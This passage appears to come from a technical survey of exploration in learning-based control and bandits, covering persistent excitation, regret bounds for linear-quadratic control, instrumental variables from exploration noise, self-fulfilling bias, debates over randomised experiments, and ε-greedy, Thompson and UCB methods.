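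Control theorists call inputs persistently exciting if they vary enough for estimation. For the ship, this means that the squared values of every weighted sum c₁x + c₂u with c₁² + c₂² = 1 must add up to at least some fixed positive amount over every window of some fixed length. Under the rule u = −0.7x, the sum 0.7x + u is always zero, so the condition fails even in rough seas. Adding η to the rule makes that sum equal to η. Noise that shrinks toward zero eventually violates this strict version of the condition, but the estimates can still converge if the total variation keeps growing fast enough.

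Engineers in the 1970s had practical reasons to study this problem, since they often could not switch off a plant's controller to run an experiment. Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung (1975), in *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop*, derived necessary and sufficient conditions for identifying systems with one input and one output under a fixed linear feedback rule with no noise and no outside signal. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1977), in *Identification of processes in closed loop*, wrote that there had been confusion about whether identification under feedback could succeed, because some common methods fail there. They showed that methods which fit a model by minimising its prediction errors can still work when applied directly to data collected under feedback. The autopilot with a delay is another example of a system that can be identified despite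 feedback.

### The price of learning

Noise improves the estimates but makes the ship weave. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, work out how much noise to add.

After T steps with noise of variance σ², the error in the estimated parameters is of order 1/(σ√T). Under certainty equivalence, the controller loses an amount per step proportional to the square of that error, or 1/(σ²T). Over T steps this comes to about 1/σ². (A controller that updates its estimate each time its data double spends about half of all its steps on the latest estimate, so the size of the latest error is a fair guide to the whole.) The noise itself costs about σ² a step, or Tσ² in total. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret is

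1/σ² + Tσ².

For 10,000 steps, three noise levels give the following.

| Noise variance σ² | Loss from wrong estimates | Loss from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,001 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,001 |

The total is smallest when σ² = 1/√T, where it equals 2√T. If T isn't known in advance, the variance can shrink with time. If the variance at step t is t^(−α), with α between 0 and 1, the noise adds about T^(1−α) to the regret and the wrong estimates add about T^α. The two grow at the same rate when α = 1/2, which again gives regret of order √T.

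The calculation depends on the loss being proportional to the squared error. On the unstable ship, a gain of 0.70 instead of 0.79 raises the cost by 1.8%, and halving that error cuts the excess to about 0.4%. In an earlier analysis, from 2018, Sarah Dean and co-authors used a controller designed to tolerate errors in the model, and could bound its loss only in proportion to the error itself. With that bound, the regret becomes √T/σ + Tσ², the best noise variance shrinks like t^(−1/3), and the total regret grows like T^(2/3). Over a million steps, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000, again ignoring constants.

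The squared-error bound, which gives the better rate, holds only once the estimates are close enough to the truth. The pair a = 0.57 and b = 0.1 also fits the records of the unstable ship under a gain of 0.7, but the best gain for that pair is only about 0.08, which would make the real ship's heading error grow by about 12% a step. Mania and colleagues point out that the more cautious controller tolerates larger errors, so it may be the better choice until the estimates improve.

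Most of these methods also need either a controller that keeps the system stable from the start or very accurate initial estimates. *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (2025) removes this requirement but assumes that the designer can specify a stable system for the controller to imitate. Without one of these starting points, an unstable ship may be far off course before the added noise has produced any useful data.

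### Why more careful probing cannot improve the rate

*Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (Simchowitz and Foster, 2020) proves that when the whole system is unknown, no method can bring regret down from √T to something like the log T that many researchers had hoped for. For almost any system and any control method, there is a nearby system on which the method's regret is at least of order √T.

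The proof uses pairs like the two ships. One ship has parameters a and b and best gain k₀, and the other has parameters a + k₀δ and b + δ. Both have the same coefficient a − bk₀ under the gain k₀, so we cannot tell them apart from data collected while controlling the original ship well. But their best gains differ by an amount proportional to δ. For the unstable ship and δ = 0.1, the best gain rises from 0.794 to 0.817.

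Let δ be T^(−1/4). An autopilot that can't tell the two ships apart will use the wrong gain on at least one of them and lose about Tδ², which is √T. To tell them apart, it must depart from the gain k₀ by amounts whose squares add up to about 1/δ², which is also √T. Each departure causes a loss proportional to its square, so the total loss is again about √T.

Simchowitz and Foster also prove that certainty equivalence with simple random noise achieves this rate, up to logarithmic factors, and that its dependence on the size of the system is the best possible. For a system with d_x state variables and d_u inputs, the regret is of order

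√(d_u² × d_x × T).

Doubling the number of inputs therefore doubles the regret, while doubling the number of state variables raises it by about 40%. Like the autopilot, the paper's controller learns a − bk faster than it learns the rest, and the √T growth in regret comes only from the part it learns slowly.

A method with the best possible rate can still explore inefficiently over a short run. *Optimistic robust linear quadratic dual control* (2019) compares plain noise with probing aimed at the parameters that matter most for control. In its 100-step example, plain noise slightly improved later control, but not enough to offset the cost of exploring. Targeted probing had the lowest total cost. One simulated system is weak evidence, but the result is compatible with the theory, which does not specify the constant in front of √T.

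The noise schedule that minimises regret estimates b slowly. If the variance shrinks like 1/√t, the standard error of b shrinks like T^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as much data, compared with four times under constant noise. An engineer who wants an accurate model of the ship for some other purpose should therefore add more noise than one who only wants to steer it.

### When good control is informative

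A controller that performs well can sometimes learn the whole system as a by-product. *On Adaptive Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (Faradonbeh, Tewari and Michailidis, 2018) considers any controller whose average regret goes to zero. Such a controller's gain must approach the best one, and it can learn from its records how the system behaves under that gain. For the unstable ship, the autopilot would eventually learn that the best gain is 0.794 and that a − bk is then 0.406. Only the pair a = 1.2 and b = 1 satisfies both conditions.

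With several state variables, a becomes a matrix A that describes how the current state carries over to the next. If there are p state variables and r inputs, the set of systems that good control cannot distinguish has dimension

(p − rank A) × r.

The rank of A is the number of independent directions in which the state carries over. If A has full rank, the dimension is zero and good control is enough for consistency. In the one-variable case, A has full rank when a is not zero. When a is zero, past errors vanish by themselves, so the best autopilot leaves the rudder alone and never learns b, which it doesn't need.

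The fact that almost every matrix has full rank does not show that noise is unnecessary, because the theorem covers only controllers that already do well, and certainty equivalence may not be one of them. The estimate a = 0.993 and b = 0.705, for example, kept the autopilot at the wrong gain. Such self-confirming estimates form a set of zero area, but that alone does not make them unlikely. The advertiser's wrong equilibria also lay on a curve, and the advertiser almost always ended up there.

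Faradonbeh and colleagues avoid these estimates by adding noise to the estimated system instead of to each action. Their controller keeps its gain fixed for a period, re-estimates the system, adds a random error to the new estimate, and uses the best gain for the perturbed estimate in the next, longer period. The random errors shrink roughly like t^(−1/4), so their variance shrinks roughly like t^(−1/2), as in the earlier calculation. Regret is again of order √T, up to a logarithmic factor. Thompson's scheme, which here draws a whole system at random from the current posterior distribution, achieves nearly the same rate.

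Prior knowledge can make most of this noise unnecessary. If the shipbuilder has measured b, the autopilot can calculate a from the coefficient a − bk, and ordinary steering provides all the data it needs. Faradonbeh and colleagues prove that regret can fall to order log² T when prior knowledge rules out enough alternatives, for example by specifying which entries of the matrices are zero.

*Controller Identifiability* (Liu, 2026) finds that the achievable regret depends on whether some small change in the system would alter what the best controller should be while leaving the system's behaviour under its current best controller the same. If no such change exists, regret of order log T is possible. If one does, the worst-case regret near that system is of order √T. If no small change in the system affects the best controller to first order, regret stays below a constant. This result and the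 rank condition are two descriptions of the same fact. When a is not zero, every change in a and b that leaves this behaviour the same alters the best gain. A controller that does well must therefore have learned a and b, and learning them causes regret of order √T.

Whether a hidden change matters also depends on what the autopilot is meant to minimise. Suppose it is x² alone, with no penalty for using the rudder. The best gain is then a/b, which brings the average next error to zero. Hidden changes under that gain multiply a and b by the same factor, such as from (1.2, 1) to (0.6, 0.5), so they leave the best gain unchanged. Wrong gains can also be detected. An autopilot that mistook the unstable ship for the steady one would set k to 1.7 and expect a coefficient of zero, but would find 1.2 − 1.7 = −0.5. This resembles the rule in the previous section that aims at a target and escapes incomplete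 learning.

*Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee, 2026) extends Liu's condition to problems where some or all inputs carry no penalty. Its controller adds noise only during a warm-up whose length grows like log T, then relies on certainty equivalence. Its expected regret is of order log² T whenever the condition holds. The controller starts with a gain that keeps the system stable and returns to that gain permanently if the estimates look dangerous. A bad start could cause losses for the rest of the run, so the warm-up has to lengthen with T to make a bad start less likely and keep the expected loss small.

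### Schedules that respond to the data, and actions that come in kinds

A fixed noise schedule such as t^(−1/2) depends on a constant that somebody has to choose. Huang and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Driven Exploration*, object that engineers spend a lot of effort tuning such constants and that regret bounds don't count this effort. A schedule that only reduces the noise also can't increase it if it is already too small. Their method adjusts both the variance of the actions and the weight that its objective gives to randomness, according to how learning is going.

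After N rounds of learning, its regret is at most of order N^(3/4), the same as the best earlier result for a method of this kind with a fixed schedule. The evidence for adapting the noise therefore comes from simulations, in which the adaptive method had lower regret. The N^(3/4) rate is not directly comparable with √T, because the problem runs in continuous time, its random shocks grow with the state and the action, and the method never estimates the system's parameters. The analysis covers only systems with a single state variable.

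Adding a small random number makes sense for a rudder, but not for a choice between a breathing exercise and a walk. Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, study an app that recommends at most one of M treatments each day. Its state x is the patient's capacity to engage with treatment, which changes according to

x' = ax + b·u + c·d + w.

Here u records which treatment the app recommended, and d records whether the patient followed the recommendation. The coefficients b and c each have one entry per treatment, so a recommendation can be a burden in itself even if following it builds a habit. Patients with a higher x are more likely to follow a recommendation.

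The paper replaces added noise with an (r, k)-exploratory policy. In every block of k decisions, at least a share r must be drawn uniformly at random from the M treatments and the option of recommending nothing. The app can choose which days to randomise and follow any rule on the others. With three treatments, blocks of ten days and r = 0.2, at least two days in each block are random. Over 360 days, that is at least 72 random days, or about 18 for each of the four options. Requiring random draws in every block serves the same purpose as the fixed window in persistent excitation, since the app can't do all its exploring in the first month and then stop.

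Pulick and colleagues prove that the errors in a, b and c are then at most of order M²/(r√T), up to logarithmic factors. Doubling the share of random days halves this bound, as does collecting data for four times as long. They suspect that the M² overstates how much harder the problem becomes with more treatments. The proof also assumes that the app observes x accurately every day, which in practice means relying on patients' self-reports. And it assumes that nothing unrecorded affects both whether patients follow a recommendation and how engaged they are later. Illness could affect both, as with the user who switched notifications off when ill, and would then bias the estimate of c even though the recommendations are random.

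Because the share of random days never falls, regret grows in proportion to T. Pulick and colleagues accept this for a randomised trial, which is run to estimate effects, but not for an app meant to treat the patient. For the app they propose a separate algorithm, UCB-BOLD, which gives a bonus to actions with uncertain effects and so explores only while a better policy might still exist. Its regret is of order √T up to logarithmic factors, but it can leave a treatment's effect poorly estimated once it has enough evidence that another recommendation is better.

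## What randomness adds when causes are hidden

A seller with two fixed test prices can learn a demand curve, and an autopilot that switches between two gains can learn the effect of its rudder. Neither needs to randomise, because those models have no unrecorded factor that affects both the action and the outcome. When there is such a factor, the source of the variation in actions matters as well as its size.

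Della Vecchia and Basu (2023), in *Stochastic Online Instrumental Variable Regression*, give the example of a restaurant owner who raises prices when a festival comes to town. The festival also brings customers, and the sales records don't include it. In their invented numbers, raising the price by one unit lowers sales by one unit, but an analyst who regresses sales on price estimates a fall of only 0.5.

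Suppose the owner experiments by alternating between a high price one week and a low price the next. This works if festivals are equally common in high-price and low-price weeks. If the town holds a street market every second week, the comparison is biased, and more weeks of data won't help. If the owner instead tosses a coin each week to set the price, the price can't depend on the market schedule or on anything else that nobody thought to record. The high-price weeks may still include more market weeks by chance, but that imbalance shrinks as weeks accumulate, and the standard error allows for it.

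The coin flip also gives every week a known propensity of one half. The alternating calendar gives each week a propensity of 0 or 1, so the analyst has to assume that odd and even weeks are alike.

### Exploration noise as an instrument

The owner can keep setting prices and add a random amount to each one. Let x be the price and y the sales, both measured from their averages:

y = βx + u, with x = π(s) + η.

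Here π(s) is the price that the owner would choose after seeing s, which the records omit. The term u is everything else that moves sales, including festivals, and η is the random amount. Let π and u each have variance 1 and covariance 0.5, and let η have variance 0.25. Least squares then converges to

cov(x, y) / var(x) = β + 0.5/1.25 = β + 0.4.

If β is −1, the analyst estimates −0.6 with the noise and would have estimated −0.5 without it, so adding noise and running the same regression hardly helps. To cut the bias to 0.05 this way, η would need a variance of 9, nine times that of the owner's own pricing.

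The remedy is to use η as an instrumental variable, something that shifts the action and affects the outcome only through the action. Because η is independent of π and u, its covariance with sales is β × 0.25 and its covariance with price is 0.25. The ratio is β. With n observations the standard error is about

√(var(u) / (n × var(η))),

which is 0.02 for 10,000 observations. With a noise variance of 0.01 it would be 0.1. The calculation needs η itself, so the log must hold either the random amount or the price that the owner first chose. If it holds only the final price, the restaurant has paid for the noise and can't use it to remove the bias.

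Della Vecchia and Basu's analyst uses the cost of ingredients as the instrument and gets −1.01. This approach assumes that festivals don't affect ingredient costs, which is doubtful in a small town where every restaurant is buying more food. Using a random draw as the instrument removes the need for that assumption, but the draw may still affect sales other than through the price. If each random discount comes with a sign in the window, the sign itself may bring in customers.

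An instrument also helps when the system controls only part of the action. In the earlier example of an app user who switches off notifications when ill, comparing days by the result of the coin flip gave the effect of sending a reminder. Suppose sending a reminder adds 400 steps on average and raises the chance that the user sees one from 0 to 0.8. Dividing 400 by 0.8 gives 500 steps, the average effect of seeing a reminder on days when the user would see one if the app sent it. In 2018 Nathan Kallus studied bandits in which every action is a nudge of this kind.

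Control engineers use outside signals in the same way. In the autopilot example, the estimate of the rudder's effect b already used the added noise as an instrument. If a swell pushes the ship the same way for several steps, the current error is correlated with the current push, and least squares gets the coefficient a − bk wrong. The previous step's noise is still a valid instrument, because it affected the current error and is unrelated to the swell. Dividing its covariance with the next error by its covariance with the current error gives a − bk.

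Szentpéteri and Csáji (2023), in *Non-Asymptotic State-Space Identification of Closed-Loop Stochastic Linear Systems using Instrumental Variables*, use instruments to get exact confidence regions from limited data. Their feedback rule adds an outside signal, which can be a changing setpoint or noise. Under feedback, each disturbance changes later states and therefore later commands, so the regressors depend on the disturbances. The method replaces the regressors with instruments that are independent of the disturbances.

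For each candidate model, the method multiplies the prediction errors by the instruments and adds up the results. It then recomputes the sum, say 19 times, each time flipping the signs of the errors at random. If the disturbances are independent over time and symmetric about zero, the true model's original sum is equally likely to hold any rank among the 20. So if the engineer discards every candidate whose original sum is the largest of its 20, the remaining region contains the true model with a probability of exactly 95%.

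### Estimates that produce their own evidence

A random action is independent of hidden causes, but the covariates the system uses to choose its actions may not be. *Dynamic Selection in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Li, Luo and Zhang, 2021) shows that a learner can then settle on a wrong answer even though it keeps collecting varied data.

One of their examples is a website that recommends sports articles. It records each reader's age but not how much free time the reader has, which also affects engagement. Let v be the recorded characteristic, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Showing the article brings in αv + ε, where ε includes the effect of free time and is related to v. Showing something else brings in a known reward of 1. If the site's estimate of α is α̂, it shows the article only to readers with v above 1/α̂, and only those readers provide data about α. In the long run the least-squares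 estimate has to satisfy

α̂ = α + cov(v, ε | v > 1/α̂) / var(v | v > 1/α̂).

The estimate appears on both sides because it determines which readers produce the data used to calculate it. Li and colleagues construct a case in which the true α is 15. The table shows the estimate at each step of one round.

| Current estimate | Readers who see the article | Slope added by the hidden cause | Next estimate |
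|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | v above 0.5 | −13 | 2 |
| 5 | v above 0.2 | −10 | 5 |
| 10 | v above 0.1 | −5 | 10 |
| 15 (the truth) | v above 0.067 | −2.9 | 12.1 |
| None (random display) | a random sample of all readers | +2 | 17 |

A site that estimates α at 2 shows the article to the upper half of readers. Among them, the hidden cause lowers engagement as v rises, so the regression gives 2 again. Li and colleagues call the gap between such an estimate and the true value self-fulfilling bias. If a site starts with the correct value, its estimate falls to 12.1, then 11.1, and eventually 10. An estimate of 5 also reproduces itself, but estimates slightly above or below 5 drift away from it. In 500 simulated runs, most ended near 2 or 10.

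Unlike the advertiser whose budget stopped changing, the site keeps seeing readers with different values of v, but its estimate becomes increasingly precise around the wrong number. Li and colleagues prove that a suitable hidden cause can produce any number of these resting points, at any values. They suggest this could help explain why similar firms persist with different practices.

The size of the bias is a poor guide to how much reward the site loses. If the reward from showing the article is 15v, a site stuck at an estimate of 2 loses about 19% of what the best rule would earn. A site stuck at 10 loses only about 0.1%, because it misjudges only the few readers with v between 0.067 and 0.1.

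Showing the article at random removes the selection caused by the cut-off but leaves the original relation between age and free time, so the estimate is 17. If the site wants engagement from any source, it does not need α, because it can use random display to estimate average engagement at each age, including the effect of free time. It needs α if the relation between age and free time may change, or if ε is measurement error that brings the site no real benefit. The regret in Li and colleagues' analysis excludes ε, so it best fits these two cases.

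Estimating α requires an instrument for v, something that shifts the covariate before the system acts and is unrelated to ε. Li and colleagues call this ex-ante exploration. Such an instrument would be hard to find for age. The site could advertise to older people in randomly chosen weeks, but the readers who responded might have more free time than most.

When suitable instruments exist, the three-phase algorithm IV-Greedy uses two-stage least squares. This method first predicts the covariates from the instruments, then regresses the outcome on those predictions.

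1. It chooses actions at random with equal probability and applies two-stage least squares to each action's data separately.
2. It takes the action that looks best but keeps the estimates fixed. This builds up data from a nearly optimal rule.
3. It goes on taking the action that looks best and updates its estimates every period, with a single two-stage regression covering all actions.

The single regression is necessary because separate regressions fail when the choice of action depends on v. Suppose v is the sum of an instrument and a hidden part. A reader with a low value of the instrument sees the article only if the hidden part is high. Among the readers who see it, the instrument and the hidden part are therefore related, so the instrument is no longer valid. Keeping every reader in one regression avoids this selection, but the regression also needs instruments for the choice of action.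 Li and colleagues build nine instruments from two variables in their simulation, using thresholds such as whether a variable exceeds 2.

The first two phases have lengths proportional to log T, and total regret is of order log T. In 1,000 runs of 20,000 periods each, with 50 periods in each of those two phases, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. A version that kept the regressions separate gave an estimate of about 1.1 for a coefficient whose true value was 2, and its intervals contained the true value in 0.3% of runs.

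Zhang, Chen and Singh (2022), in *Causal Bandits*, consider a platform that recommends products whose sellers set prices in anticipation of demand the platform can't see. Their algorithm, BanditIV, combines two-stage least squares with a preference for options whose rewards might be high. A variant, ε-BanditIV, also picks a random option with probability ε_t in round t. The variant's estimates are consistent if t × ε_t² grows without limit, and its regret stays near order √T if ε_t shrinks about as fast as 1/√t. Setting ε_t to √(log t / t) meets both conditions and means exploring about 6% of the time at round 2,000.

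In simulations with 50 options and 2,000 rounds, both versions had lower regret and less biased estimates than Thompson's scheme or a standard optimistic method that ignored the hidden cause. BanditIV had lower regret than ε-BanditIV but more biased estimates. Zhang and colleagues also ran the algorithms on records from advertising auctions, where the two standard methods' errors were about three times as large as those of the new versions. However, they simulated the instrument for this test, so the results are weak evidence that advertisers can find a valid one. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the volume of political advertising, which displaces commercial advertisements. An advertiser could also randomise its bids, since a random bid changes the chance of winning and is unrelated to demand.

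### When the measured reward is wrong

Li, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Asymptotic Theory for IV-Based Reinforcement Learning with Potential Endogeneity*, describe a similar loop, which they call reinforcement bias. A delivery platform sets the strength of its riders' incentives to θ times its number of users and wants to learn the best θ. Stronger incentives also lead riders to push customers for good ratings, so measured performance exceeds true performance by m times the square of the incentive. When the platform uses a multiplier θ, its regression gives

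θ* + mθ,

where θ* is the true value. Suppose θ* is 0.25 and m is 0.5. A platform that starts at 0.25 estimates 0.375, adopts that, then estimates 0.4375, and so on. The sequence converges to θ*/(1 − m), which is 0.5, twice the right strength. If stronger incentives also bring in future users, the final value can be higher still, about 0.61 in one of the paper's cases.

The proposed correction adds instruments to Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. An instrument must affect which action is taken and be unrelated to the error in the measured reward. It's hard to see what could meet both conditions for the riders. A randomly chosen incentive gives them the same reason to push for ratings as any other incentive, so randomising it would let the platform measure the effect on ratings accurately, but not the effect on satisfaction. The platform would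 do better to find a measure that riders can't influence.

### The choice that a coin overrides

Randomisation can also discard useful information. In 2015 Elias Bareinboim, Andrew Forney and Judea Pearl illustrated this with a casino that has two slot machines. Players are drawn to one machine or the other depending on whether they are drunk and whether a machine is blinking, and the casino sets its payouts to exploit this. Players who follow their inclination win 15% of the time on either machine. An inspector who assigns players to machines at random finds that both pay out 30% of the time.

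Both figures are correct. The inspector's figure averages players who got the machine they wanted, at 15%, with players who got the other one, at 45%. A bandit algorithm that ignores the inclination measures no difference between the machines and can't do better than 30%. If it records which machine the player wants before assigning one, and includes that choice in the state, random assignment soon shows that the player should use the other machine. The algorithm doesn't need to observe drunkenness or blinking, because the intended choice carries enough information about them. A hospital that randomises between two drugs could likewise record which drug the doctor would have prescribed before revealing the assignment.

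An informed person's choice of who gets treated can be useful even without randomisation. Humphreys (2016), in *Why a Bayesian researcher might prefer observational data*, imagines a researcher who has two subjects and can either assign treatment at random or leave the choice to someone who knows more about them. That person wants to make the treatment look good with probability q, and to make it look bad otherwise. If the researcher initially expects no effect on average, delegating gives an expected squared error no larger than randomising does, whatever q is. But the researcher has to know q and reason correctly about the person's motives, which is hard to do in practice.

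### Whether experimenters should randomise

Some statisticians doubt that an experimenter with full control over treatment should randomise at all. Kasy, in *Why Experimenters Might Not Always Want to Randomize* (2016), treats assigning treatments as a decision like any other. The expected error of a randomised design is a weighted average of the expected errors of the assignments it might produce, so it can't be lower than that of the best assignment, just as adding noise to an estimate can't improve it.

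Kasy's example has four subjects, whose recorded covariate x is 0, 1, 2 and 3 respectively. Each subject's outcome equals x, plus 1 if treated, plus noise with a variance of one. The experimenter compares the average outcomes of the treated and untreated groups. Treating the subjects at 1 and 2, or those at 0 and 3, gives both groups an average x of 1.5, so x can't bias the comparison. The middle column of the table gives Kasy's mean squared errors as the design becomes less random.

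| Design | Outcomes rise with x | Middle two subjects do better by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Any split with someone in each group | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Two treated, two untreated | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| One treated from each neighbouring pair | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Only the two best-balanced splits | 1.0 | 10.0 |

Kasy also argues that identification requires a controlled trial, but not necessarily a randomised one. This is correct when the subjects are a random sample and the assignment, like the reminder app's rule, depends only on recorded information. The argument doesn't apply to the restaurant, where the owner's unrecorded knowledge affects the price.

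Balancing x also leaves no value of x with both a treated and an untreated subject, so the comparison depends on beliefs about how outcomes change with x. In the last column of the table, those beliefs are wrong. Outcomes don't rise with x, but the subjects at 1 and 2 do better by 3 for some other reason. The two splits that looked best are now the worst, because each puts both of those subjects in the same group. Kasy accepts that other models can change the ranking and proposes averaging over a prior, a set of beliefs about which models are likely, but readers of the experiment may not share that prior.

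Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Experimenters*, build this disagreement into the problem. Their experimenter maximises

λ × (expected payoff under the experimenter's own beliefs) + (1 − λ) × (expected payoff under the least favourable beliefs in the audience).

The audience might be a drug regulator or a journal's referees, or it might stand for the experimenter's self-doubt. When λ is 1, only the experimenter's beliefs count, and randomisation is never strictly better.

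A fixed assignment is vulnerable to a sceptic because each person gets only one treatment, so there is always some treatment that at least half of the people did not get. Suppose a sceptic believes that this half would either all succeed or all fail on that treatment, with equal probability, and that every other chance of success is 50%. Given to everyone, the treatment would then succeed 75% or 25% of the time, compared with 50% for the alternative. The experiment provides no evidence about which rate is right, so the sceptic expects a 50% success rate from any decision based on it. Knowing the answer would raise the expected rate to 62.5%. A larger sample doesn't help if the sceptic's doubts always concern the people who didn't get the treatment.

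With random assignment, about half of any large group gets each treatment, so the same sceptic would expect to learn the answer. Banerjee and colleagues prove that the loss from a standard randomised trial shrinks to zero as the sample grows, under every belief held in the audience. Randomising is therefore strictly best when the sample is large and the audience matters enough. With a small sample and a λ close to 1, a fixed assignment is usually strictly best. Their example is the head of a private company who has few data points and nobody else to convince.

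A committed Bayesian can object that once the draw has produced a particular assignment, a sceptic can find beliefs under which that assignment is uninformative. Banerjee and colleagues' model rules this out because the audience's beliefs don't depend on the draw. That seems reasonable, since a sceptic who raises a doubt only after seeing the assignment has to explain why chance would have produced an assignment that fits the doubt. If the experimenter chose the assignment, the sceptic can suspect that the choice favoured one result.

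In practice the two sides recommend similar designs. Kasy allows randomising among assignments that are close to the best and, if anyone might have manipulated the covariates, suggests a final coin flip to decide which group gets the treatment. Banerjee and colleagues examine rerandomisation, where the experimenter draws several assignments and keeps the most balanced one. They find that a moderate number of draws weakens the protection against sceptics only slightly, while redrawing until the balance is perfect amounts to choosing the assignment by hand. They also advise accepting a fixed share of the possible assignments, such as the best-balanced 5%, rather than setting an absolute standard of balance, which few assignments might meet.

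## Exploration in bandits and reinforcement learning

A trial with fixed assignment probabilities keeps giving some people the worse treatment until it ends. A bandit algorithm adjusts its choices as results arrive, so it chooses poor actions less often but also learns less about them.

Suppose an app sends one of two messages each morning. Message A gets the user out for a walk on 50% of days and message B on 40%, but the app doesn't know these rates at first. If it tries each message once and then greedily sends the one with the better average, there is a 20% chance that A fails on its first day while B succeeds. A's average then stays at zero and B's stays above zero, so the app sends B forever. Averaged over many such apps, the loss never falls below 0.02 walks a day. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first general proofs that greedy choice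 fails in bandits, including when it starts with many samples of each action.

### Three ways to keep trying the other message

An ε-greedy app sends the message that currently looks better with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of the two at random with equal probability. At ε = 0.1, the propensities are 0.95 for the message that looks better and 0.05 for the other, however strong the evidence is. Overlap therefore holds in every state that keeps recurring, and an analyst can estimate each message's average result in each of those states without modelling how users respond. Over 10,000 days, the random picks alone form a trial with about 500 days per message, which puts the true difference of 0.1 about three standard errors from zero.

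The app sends B on 5% of days forever, so it keeps giving up reward for this information at a constant rate. Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) object in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* that such methods never stop trying an action, even when the evidence against it is overwhelming. They raise the same objection to Boltzmann exploration, which gives each action a probability proportional to exp(estimate/η). With η = 0.05 and estimates of 0.4 for B and 0.5 for the alternative, B gets about 12% of days, whether the estimates come from fifty days of data or fifty million.

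Thompson's scheme does take the amount of evidence into account. To get the right odds, the app draws a plausible success rate for each message from its current posterior distribution and sends the message with the higher draw. If the distributions for A and B are centred on 0.5 and 0.4, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, the app sends B about one day in 13. With four times as much data the standard deviations halve, and it sends B about one day in 430. These propensities are positive and the app can calculate them, but it has to log them every day because they keep changing. Late in the run, a single day with B may carry a weight of several hundred, so one unusual day can dominate the estimate.

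An upper confidence bound method explores without randomising. In the version that Peter Auer and co-authors published in 2002, the app sends the message with the highest value of

average result + √(2 log t / n),

where t is the number of days so far and n is the number of days on which it sent that message. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It grows slowly while a message goes unused, so the app always comes back to it eventually. If the averages stay near their true values, B gets about 250 of the first 1,000 days and about 2,500 of the first million.

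The past results fully determine today's message, so its propensity is 1 and the other message's is 0. The app still learns both averages if results don't depend on when a message is sent. But if it launches in winter, when people walk less, and sends B mostly in the first few months, B will look worse than it is. Reweighting can't correct the comparison because every propensity is 0 or 1. Raw averages from Thompson's scheme have the same fault, but the analyst can correct them by reweighting.

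| Method | Chance of sending B when A looks better | What the log identifies |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | Always 5% | The average result of each message in every recurring state |
| Thompson's scheme | Falls as evidence against B builds up | The same averages, but with less and less new information about B |
| Upper confidence bound | 0 on most days, 1 on the rest | The averages, provided that nothing else changes over time |

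### Low regret with poor estimates

Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that, for a given pair of messages, the regret of the best methods grows in proportion to log T. Each day with B adds the same amount of regret, so the number of days with B also grows in proportion to log T. After a million days of the upper confidence bound method, the standard error is about 0.0005 for A's average and 0.01 for B's. An even split would have given a standard error of about 0.0007 for both. Halving the error for B takes four times as many trials of B, so the app would have to run until about day 10²⁴.

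The estimate for B is still consistent, because the app never entirely stops trying B. With enough prior knowledge, a bandit can have no regret and learn nothing. If A is known to work on 50% of days and B on either 40% or 45%, the app should always send A, so it will never learn which figure is right for B. With a constant ε, the app eventually learns both averages to any desired precision, but its regret grows in proportion to T.

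Poor estimates of poor actions do no harm while the app keeps choosing between the same two messages for the same purpose. They matter if users tire of A, or if a designer wants to reuse the log elsewhere, as with the advertiser who plans to enter another market. (The averages also tend to be biased, since a message that starts with bad luck gets fewer chances to recover, which is a problem for anyone who analyses adaptive trials.)

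### Why random draws work in linear bandits

Some systems have too many actions to try each one separately. In a linear bandit, each action is described by a list of numbers, such as the length, tone and timing of a message, and its average reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. The unknown weights θ are the same for every action, so trying one action gives information about others. Thompson sampling draws a θ from a distribution around the current estimate and takes the action with the highest average reward under that θ. The distribution is wider in the directions in which past actions have varied less.

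For years, Thompson sampling in linear bandits worked better in practice than theory could explain. The proofs relied only on optimistic draws, those whose highest predicted reward is at least the true reward of the best action. To make such draws common enough, theorists widened the sampling distribution by a factor of about √d, where d is the number of features. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this extra noise raised the bound on regret after n rounds from d√n to d^(3/2)√n, a tenfold increase with 100 features.

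Abeille, Janz and Pike-Burke (2025), in *When and why randomised exploration works (in linear bandits)*, prove a regret bound of order d√n log n without the widening. When the actions form a sphere, this is within a logarithmic factor of d√n, the best order any method can achieve. They attribute the result to pessimistic draws exploring as well as optimistic ones.

In a simplified case with two features, the actions are the points of a disc of radius 1 and θ has length 1, so choosing an action amounts to choosing a direction. A draw that is off by a small angle φ lowers the reward by about φ²/2. It also adds about φ² to the precision of the estimate at right angles to the best direction, whether the draw was too optimistic or too pessimistic. If that precision is P, a typical φ² is about 1/P, so P grows by about 1/P each round. After t rounds, P is of order √t, the variance of the draws has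 shrunk like 1/√t, and the total regret is of order √t. The sampling rule produces this decrease in variance automatically, whereas control engineers had to choose the schedule for the autopilot's noise.

The disc works because its edge is smooth and curved everywhere. At a corner, a slightly different θ often leaves the best action unchanged, so the draw produces no variation. Along a flat side, a tiny change in θ can move the best action from one end to the other. Other researchers have built examples with a "trap" action, which earns less than the best one and reveals nothing, where the unwidened scheme's regret can grow in proportion to n. A finite catalogue of products doesn't meet the theorem's conditions either. Abeille and colleagues leave open which sets of actions allow the better rate.

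They also compare random draws with forced exploration, which alternates between a fixed set of d test actions and increasingly long runs of the action that looks best. The guarantee for forced exploration weakens as θ approaches zero, because the method tests every direction equally regardless of the current estimate.

### Visiting every action in every state

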